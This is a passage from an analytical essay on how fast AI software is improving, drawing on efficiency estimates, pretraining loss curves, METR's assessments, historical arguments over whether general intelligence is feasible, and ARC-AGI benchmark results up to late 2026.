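Byrnes uses this to question Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithms improve about fourfold a year, which would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes suspects that the figure counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold gain in software, but anyone who estimates its compute by counting chips and assuming 60% use has already included that gain.

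Byrnes admits that he has never trained a large language model, while Amodei has run a company that does. The GPT-2 comparison is also a poor guide to the largest models. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the gain from the transformer itself, the biggest invention in Gundlach's list. GPT-2 was also so small that the comparison barely captures improvements that matter only at scale. The rate could therefore be 1.9 times a year for tiny models and faster at the frontier.

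### How much of it is data

Byrnes's largest factor is data, and a more careful experiment supports this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with different pairings of recipe and text, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They couldn't compare loss fairly because the training text varied, so they compared the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks.

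Over six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9 times a year, the same as in Byrnes's breakdown. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so newer models helped even with older data.

In 2019 the public training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and it totaled about nine billion tokens. By 2025 developers were starting from the whole web and training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model.

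Patel and Han think the main contribution of work on models was to make large training runs possible, so they warn against concluding that it hardly mattered. As networks grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many of the most important inventions prevent this. An experiment with small models shows little of their benefit. Small models also benefit more from carefully chosen text, because they can store less of what they learn. A large model may do better with a bigger collection of lower quality.

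Synthetic data and distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, could explain bigger jumps. The Epoch newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute, a more than thirtyfold saving if the teacher's own training is excluded. Distillation therefore explains how other models catch up quickly much better than it explains how the leading model improved. The Epoch researcher also points out that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

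Data has one advantage over scale-dependent inventions as an explanation. According to the Epoch researcher, capabilities kept improving over the previous year although training compute did not grow much. An invention that helps only as compute grows would have contributed little that year, but better data could still have improved capabilities.

### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain, researchers at the independent evaluator METR, got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

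These numbers look small because the loss is a logarithm. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40%. overfeed.news gives a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of about 47%, for the OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which a developer would reach from 0.76 in about half a year at the new pace.

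The acceleration is more surprising than it looks from the slopes alone, because under a scaling law, steady growth in effective compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly. If the measurements are sound, either compute or the efficiency of OpenAI's training must have grown much faster than before.

The published figures don't show how much faster. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers, the effective compute needed to reduce the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.91 to 0.76 depends heavily on the irreducible loss. It takes about 95 times as much if the irreducible loss is 0.5, and about 17 times as much if it is 0.3. Neither estimate separates the effect of bigger training runs from that of better software. Raschka wanted to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate them.

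The figure of seven also depends on how slow progress looks in the earlier period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, slightly more than Cotra and Denain's line falls over the whole period to February 2026. After GPT-4, loss hardly changed for almost three years, so a straight line describes the period poorly.

The plateau may partly be an effect of measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. With a larger vocabulary, each token covers more text on average and is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. This could hide some progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 if the later models kept the same tokenizer. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small.

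Another objection, from Toby Ord, is that the test set consists of code and that recent models train on more code than older ones did. Ivanov checked this by measuring the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures agreed closely, and the choice between them hardly affected his results. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, though OpenAI's models could differ from the open ones.

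If the acceleration is real, it may not last. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and then used computing power for which it had lacked a successful method. The loss would fall quickly for a while, then more slowly again.

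A backlog clearing all at once is at least as plausible as a permanent change of pace. Less than a year of data follows the break, and the two would look much the same over so short a time. If loss is still falling by about 0.15 a year in 2028, a backlog will no longer explain it.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing the company's loss curve, from the first Claude model to recent internal ones. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

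Kaplan, however, sees drawbacks in Pachocki's proposal that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Loss can fail to reflect large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, but on the scale that Ho and colleagues constructed, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 a year on that scale, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress. With k at 0.168, producing the same gap by increasing training compute alone would have taken about 80 times as much compute.

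That last number is rough, because k is so uncertain and o3 may have had other advantages. Gundlach and colleagues cite a lower estimate, that the general shift to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models also cost more to run, and measures of training efficiency don't include that cost.

### Trends in capability

Capability scores reflect everything that improves a model, including gains that loss doesn't measure, but they don't separate the effects of software from those of compute. They also show an acceleration, though it is earlier and smaller than the one in the loss data. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew 90% faster from April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate, began growing 40% faster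 around October 2024. Both changes came around when developers introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

A break in a trend is easy to find by accident. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data that contained no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found a break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Other measures also show a change that year, and there is an obvious cause, so the evidence for a real change is stronger than the error rate alone suggests. But the measures cover many of the same models, so they are not independent.

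Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found that progress had accelerated on three. The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on such restricted conditions. If so, the acceleration of 2024 partly reflected the kinds of work developers were training models to do, and an average over popular benchmarks would overstate how widely it applied.

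Good measurements may also become scarcer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's tests of public models and warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

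METR's explanation, if correct, would be the most important finding in this area, because it would mean that better models are speeding up the development of even better ones. The doubling is easier to check than its cause, and outsiders have suggested two other explanations.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, called Mythos, during the period, and a larger model can produce a jump in capability without any change in the underlying pace. METR had argued that a jump alone doesn't fit the data. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. In that case some acceleration remains, but less than a doubling.

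*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, compares how fast Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have improved. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and nobody attributed that to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and the simplest explanation for the gap may be that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning later than OpenAI did.

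This is a strong objection to treating the doubling alone as evidence of AI-assisted research. It doesn't refute METR, which saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. It also can't explain the 2026 fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning does not affect.

If the explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a technique, its pace should stay near the new level until somebody finds another technique as good. If the explanation is AI assistance, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve. In that case OpenAI, whose researchers also use AI agents heavily, should see a second acceleration in capability as well as in loss.

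## Whether fast software progress shows that general intelligence is feasible

AI software probably becomes several times more efficient each year, and some people conclude that general intelligence must be within reach. Before language models, people made a similar argument based on fast hardware progress, and critics thought software was the obstacle.

### Accelerating returns and the complexity brake

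In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This figure doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Kurzweil concluded that a technology improves exponentially until its potential runs out, and that another then takes over, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He calls each technology a paradigm, a much looser use of the word than Kuhn's. He expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019, but thought computing would keep improving. He extended the curve to predict that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress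 at the 2001 rate, and machines far more intelligent than people.

A faster computer only makes the same program finish sooner. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained in his Edge essay *One Half a Manifesto* that software followed a "reverse Moore's Law", getting slower and more bloated as chips got faster. He admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but thought the core techniques had not kept up.

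Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves developed this objection in 2011. Kurzweil expected a "singularity" by 2045, after which machines would surpass all human abilities. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves thought this might happen one day, but not soon. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out their reasoning. Human-level AI software would require understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and they thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that science advances irregularly and is slowed by what they called a complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more". Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because people would still need to know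 how its parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* mentions their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from its complete anatomy alone.

The complexity brake is plausible for neuroscience, but Allen and Greaves offered no measurements. As AI Impacts points out, slow progress toward a distant goal doesn't imply a missed deadline unless someone knows how slow the progress is and how far away the goal is. Engineers have since built systems from scratch without a detailed theory of the brain, an approach that Allen and Greaves had expected the brake to slow too.

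In *Kurzweil Responds--Singularity*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book, written partly to answer the claim that software was "stuck in the mud". He relied on a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. According to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, the advisers wrote that gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors.

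### Grace's measurements

Two years later Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checked how fast software had really improved. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records from competitions, rating lists and published tests:

| Area | Typical improvement |
|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year |
| Chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess, and one handicap stone a year in Go |
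| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 more digits a year |
| Physics simulation | Exponential growth in effective speed |
| Industrial planning (mixed integer programming) | Speed roughly doubled each year |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy |

Some of these figures include gains from faster hardware. A gain of 50 rating points a year means that this year's chess program would score about 57% against last year's, and Grace attributed roughly half of that gain to better computers. Overall, she estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. Progress was also fairly smooth over several years.

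These results contradict the claim that software was stuck. They also suggest that "vastly exceeded" is an exaggeration, because the largest gains came from examples picked after the results were known. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that software solved about twice as fast each year from 1988 to 2003, a total speed-up of about 44,000 times. Grace thought he had very likely chosen it because the speed-up was large. She trusted competitions more, since their organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results.

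In 2013, machine learning, the area that now matters most, looked like one of the weakest of the six areas in recent progress. It had since sped up, according to a later note on AI Impacts' summary of Grace's findings. Someone who used recent progress to predict which area would matter most would have chosen industrial planning.

### The modern argument

Few people now think AI software is stuck, so the argument has changed. It runs roughly as follows:

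1. AI software is improving quickly.
2. What the figures measure lies on the way to general intelligence.
3. The improvement will last long enough to get there.
4. Therefore methods continuous with today's can reach general intelligence.

The first premise is sound, even though much of the improvement comes from better data and from a few old inventions that work better at larger scale. But it establishes less than it seems to, because researchers can measure how far the compute needed for a capability has fallen only if some model has that capability. The compute needed to match GPT-2 could have fallen greatly even if nobody had ever built a better model.

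Better software also lets developers get more from the same compute. This leads to general intelligence only if more effective compute keeps producing new abilities until general intelligence is reached. People who think current methods lack an ingredient deny that it will, so fast efficiency gains give them little reason to change their minds.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that advanced technology will transform humanity if current trends continue and if superintelligence is feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely to hold, but he listed them separately. The modern argument instead tries to infer feasibility from the trend, and its second premise is supposed to connect the two.

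### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, thought this connection was usually missing. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the "first step fallacy", the mistake of treating limited early success as a sign that a project will eventually succeed. Elsewhere Dreyfus compared claims of progress in AI to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon.

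A monkey climbing a tree does get closer to the moon, and a graph of its height would show rapid improvement until it reached the top. But a low height doesn't show that a method will fail, either. In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees. It was still a step towards the moon, and engineers had grounds for thinking so because they could calculate how a rocket's final speed depends on its fuel and exhaust, and so could explain why the method would keep working.

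AI has only part of such a theory, because scaling laws predict loss but not abilities. Current methods could therefore lead to general intelligence or stop short of it, and the speed of progress does not settle which.

The worry is realistic, since Grace's planning software roughly doubled in speed every year for well over a decade but remained only planning software. Language models are a better candidate because the same model improves at many different tasks, including some its developers did not train it for. This breadth is better evidence for the second premise than any rate of improvement.

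Dreyfus goes too far when he says there is no reason to think AI is making progress or is even possible. His history mostly concerns programs built from features and rules that people specified, whereas today's networks learn their own. The logical point that early success does not prove a project will succeed still applies to these networks, although early success can make eventual success more likely.

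### Scores without a natural scale

Benchmarks make the second premise harder to test because developers can train for them, so scores may rise faster than the abilities people care about. A researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent. Grace made the broader point in 2013 that things that are easy to measure may improve faster than things that aren't. For example, researchers can easily score a speech recogniser on a fixed set of recordings, but not in all the places where people might want to use it.

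Even a trustworthy score has no natural scale. Suppose a model's accuracy on a test rises from 90% to 99% one year and to 99.9% the next. The yearly gain has shrunk tenfold, from 9 percentage points to 0.9, but progress is steady when measured by the error rate, which has fallen tenfold each year. Grace gives a similar example from chess, in which a program's speed keeps doubling and the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its rating rises in a straight line. She concludes that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by another.

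Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. To put models on one scale, Ho and colleagues had to assume a particular S-shaped curve relating a model's capability to its score. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and give different distances between the models. Similarly, the same progress can look steady on a capability index and exponential on METR's time horizon, because the index is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon.

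Rankings mostly stay the same under these changes of scale. If one model beats another on a wide range of good tests, it is probably more capable. But without a natural scale, nobody can say that AI is halfway to general intelligence, or that it will cover the remaining distance in three years at the current pace. A supporter of the argument would do better to rely on particular tasks, such as learning an unfamiliar job in a month, because whether a machine can do them doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

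### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

The third premise is that improvement will last long enough. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The standard equation is

x(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where x is the quantity that grows, M is its ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is when it reaches half the ceiling. Well below the ceiling, x grows almost exponentially. As it rises, the growth rate falls to r × (1 − x/M).

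The early part of the curve contains very little information about the ceiling. Here are two S-curves that both start at 1 and nearly double in the first year:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

After three years the curves differ by about 6%, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of software progress. After ten years one is more than five times as high as the other.

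Modis estimates that once a curve visibly bends away from the exponential, it can grow only about tenfold more. This is right if "visibly" means about 10% below the exponential, because an S-curve falls that far below when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. For effective compute, the limit would be severe, because a tenfold increase adds only 0.168 × ln(10) ≈ 0.39 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, about half the gap between GPT-4o and o3. But the estimate applies only after the bend, and the recent figures for AI show acceleration.

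Forecasters can easily see a bend in a growth curve too early, as Modis did with the internet. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, found that growth in internet use was slowing everywhere, at 68% of the population in the US, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. He declared the boom over and expected no significant growth in the rest of the world for a couple of decades. According to Asymco (2014), 81% of US residents were online by 2012, and Telecompetitor's *Pew* gives 84% of American adults for 2015. His forecast for the rest of the world was much less accurate. By the end of 2018, just over half the world's population was online. Even if that included everybody in the US and Europe, at least 40% of people elsewhere were online too. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) puts the world total at about 6 billion out of 8.3 billion.

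An S-curve was still the right shape, since no more than 100% of people can use the internet, but Modis underestimated how much growth was left. People who extrapolate exponentials have made the opposite mistake. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and turned this into a general law of acceleration. Fisher and Severini report that he predicted technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

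### When one curve follows another

Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies level off, but he replies to Modis that a new S-curve starts where the old one ends and that the whole series keeps rising exponentially. Modis accepts that curves can follow one another, but says in *there will be no singularity extended* (2011) that periods of slow growth separate them.

In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis tested the two views against a list of major historical milestones. An exponential trend would have produced new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis sees none. His S-curve puts the next around 2033, and he allows that it could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology. This is weak evidence, because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone, and a supporter of Kurzweil might nominate deep learning. The forecast also shows that a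 ceiling on growth need not rule out general intelligence, since growth can pass the human level before it levels off.

Recent AI fits Kurzweil's account slightly better. When OpenAI's pretraining loss stalled after GPT-4, reinforcement learning and long reasoning became the main source of improvement, without an obvious lull. But this is only one case, and it does not guarantee that another source will be ready the next time progress from one stalls.

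Kurzweil's answer weakens the modern argument in another way. If progress continues because new methods replace exhausted ones, general intelligence may well arrive, but possibly by a method nobody has invented yet. LeCun could agree with this. Anyone who defends the third premise with a cascade of S-curves must therefore either give up the conclusion that methods continuous with today's are enough or show that each new method will keep most of the old one, as reasoning models did.

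### When a predicted wall does not appear

A more modest argument withstands these objections. Critics have often predicted that a method would stop improving at some point, or "hit a wall." If the method improves past that point, we should be less confident that the wall exists.

Some of these predictions were quite specific about where progress would stop, whereas Dreyfus's hill analogy was not. Grace reports that in 2012 Roger Moore, a speech researcher, thought automatic transcription of conversation was approaching a minimum error rate of 20–50%. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in the same year that programs for vision and language tended to level off well below human ability, though with important exceptions.

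Bayes' rule shows why the difference matters. Let W be the theory that there is a wall, and let E be the observation that a new model passes the point in question. Then

P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) / [P(E | W) × P(W) + P(E | not W) × P(not W)]

Suppose someone starts out 60% confident in the theory and thinks a new model has an 80% chance of passing if the theory is wrong. (These numbers are invented.) If the theory firmly predicts failure, so that a model would have only a 10% chance of passing if it were true, a pass reduces confidence in it to

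0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 16%

A vaguer theory loses much less:

| How firmly the theory predicts failure | Chance of passing if the theory is true | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly | 10% | 16% | 87% |
| Loosely | 60% | 53% | 75% |
| Not at all | 80% | 60% | 60% |

The last column shows what a critic gains by risking a firm prediction. A theory that firmly predicts failure gets strong support if the failure happens, while a theory compatible with any result gets none. Critics who never say where progress will stop therefore avoid being refuted, but they also give up this support.

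Several passes can add up even against a loose theory. Three independent passes would reduce confidence in it from 60% to about 39%. But passes often aren't independent, because one improvement, such as training on checkable answers, may help a model pass all three tests. Counting only the critics' most embarrassing failed predictions would also introduce the same kind of bias that Grace found in stories about fast algorithms. A fair count would include every prediction made in advance, including supporters' failed ones.

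The calculation has a more basic limit. If there is no wall where the critics expected one, there may still be one further on. Suppose someone divides their confidence between three possibilities before the test:

| Possibility | Confidence before | Chance of passing | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall at this point | 40% | 5% | 4% |
| A wall further on, but short of general intelligence | 30% | 90% | 48% |
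| No wall before general intelligence | 30% | 90% | 48% |

Confidence that there is no wall rises from 30% to 48%, so the pass is evidence that current methods are enough. But confidence in a more distant wall rises just as much, because the pass was equally likely either way. The possibility of a distant wall is what remains of Dreyfus's objection. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers need a test that a model would probably fail if the distant wall existed, such as learning a new job over several months.

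### Which kind of feasibility the evidence supports

Fast software progress adds little to the case that general intelligence is possible in principle, which already rests on the human brain.

The claim that known methods can reach general intelligence has moderate support, mainly from the breadth of what models can do and from the absence of limits that critics predicted. The speed of improvement adds much less. The strength of this support depends on how firmly critics committed to their predictions and how many of those predictions failed.

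The speed of progress matters most for the claim that someone will build general intelligence within a stated time, but only when combined with an estimate of how much more progress is needed. If general intelligence needs a million times today's effective compute, developers will get there in six years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and in almost thirteen if it grows threefold. If it needs a trillion times today's, it will take twice as long at either rate. If current methods lack a necessary ingredient, no amount of effective compute will be enough.

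## How the predicted limits of current methods have fared

Critics predicted that current methods would fail at unfamiliar puzzles, original mathematics, long practical jobs, learning from experience and inventing new ideas. By December 2026 the best models had almost completely solved the public puzzle tests and had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. They were improving quickly at practical work but still failed at most of it. There is less evidence on learning and invention, and it gives the critics more support.

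### Puzzles nobody has seen before

François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles come closest to a controlled test in this debate, because he published the benchmark's rules in advance and keeps some of the puzzles secret. In the first two versions, each puzzle has an unknown rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

By late 2024, nobody had won the top prize in the competition on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition, called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist" and said that AGI still needed new ideas. On 20 December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to Willison's account at the time. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which had the same format as the test puzzles but different rules.

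Chollet correctly predicted that larger pretraining runs would not solve the puzzles. But o3, the reasoning model that solved them, was still built on a language model.

Chollet's second version requires the solver to combine several rules. According to The Decoder, in 2025 GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 scored 0% on it and o3 barely reached 1–2%. The third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. The scores on all three have since risen a long way:

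| Version | What is new about it | Earlier score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | An unfamiliar rule | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Several rules at once | 1–2% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A game with no instructions | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 100% |

The latest figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 holds or shares the top score on every version.

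A large company can spend a lot on such a test, so the competition for outside teams, whose systems must run offline on modest hardware, is a useful check. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, and that the best scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a task. A year later, the winning score was 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

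*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems. Frieder started with a freely available Chinese language model and compressed it to fit on four small graphics processors. Several copies of the model write short programs that might transform the grids correctly and test them on the examples. Another stage inspects the results and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 in twelve hours. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component, which is how the sufficiency view expects progress to happen.

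But the choices include searching for programs, which Chollet has recommended for years. He was right that it would help. The search didn't need an alternative to deep learning, because a language model turned out to be good at proposing the programs.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests the critics' theories better than the earlier versions did, because the solver has to act. It sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to experiment, build a model of the game and then plan.

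ARC Prize first gave the games to about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. Leaving out the players who gave up makes this baseline harder to match. A system gets full marks only if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

Leading models at first scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games (the "harness").

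ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's scores in two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long conversations. Across all reasoning-effort settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness and at least 96.7% in the other.

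The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the figure the benchmark supports. Using that figure is reasonable for comparing companies, since every model then plays under the same conditions, but less obviously right for deciding what language models can do. People remember their own thoughts while they play, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that no human player had.

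The harness can't explain all of the improvement, either. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company gave it the same kind of memory. The model also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. But three times 7.8% is only about 23%, and a newer model with similar memory scored far higher.

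More elaborate software helped older models too. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues instructed models to write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% without any change to its weights. The public games are an easier target because anyone can study them while designing the software. The team also reran games with low scores and kept the better attempt. Even so, the result suggests that the model already had much of the ability and that earlier tests had failed to bring it out.

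Astra's notes look rather like what the critics had asked for. It recorded positions, rules and plans in an algebraic shorthand it made up during the game. In one experiment with a coding tool, it wrote a maze solver, added combat rules and then a model of moving guards, and checked its predictions against its observations.

The efficiency result is more surprising than the score. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had firmly predicted that people would remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but this prediction failed within six months.

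Astra's 99.9% run was expensive, at about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed. However, the price of a given score has been falling quickly, and the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% within the competition's hardware limits.

### What the critics made of the games

Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His co-founder, Mike Knoop, wrote that there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI. This is consistent with ARC Prize's statement when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it is considering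 tests of open-ended innovation for the next version.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) treats the result as support for his own view, calling it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. He says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of failures in open-ended practical tasks.

Marcus had argued that symbols are useful and that people should write some of the rules of the world into the software. Astra worked out the rules of these games without anyone writing them in, and it invented a notation for them. The result supports the claim that symbols are useful but weakens the claim that people have to supply them.

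The games also count against LeCun's broader claim that language models can't predict the consequences of actions and so can't plan. They provide little evidence about his narrower claim concerning the physical world. An ARC-AGI-3 game, unlike a real kitchen, has sixteen colours, a short list of actions, and rules under which the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

Some evidence also suggests that the ability is less general than the top scores imply. Two models that did well on the unfamiliar problems in ARC-AGI-2 did poorly on those in ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the first and 2.55% on the second, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and 0.42%. Developers have also had the public games since March and could have trained on many similar ones, in which case the secret games would be more familiar than they were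 to GPT-5.5. The first scores on ARC-AGI-4, before developers have had time to train for it, would be the best evidence of how general the ability is.

### Original mathematics

Several of the critics' arguments implied that language models would not do original mathematics. LeCun calculated in 2023 that errors multiply with every token, which would rule out long proofs. Thomas's idea of "borrowed intelligence" implied that models would stop producing creative work without a person directing them. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced three results that test these claims.

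The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

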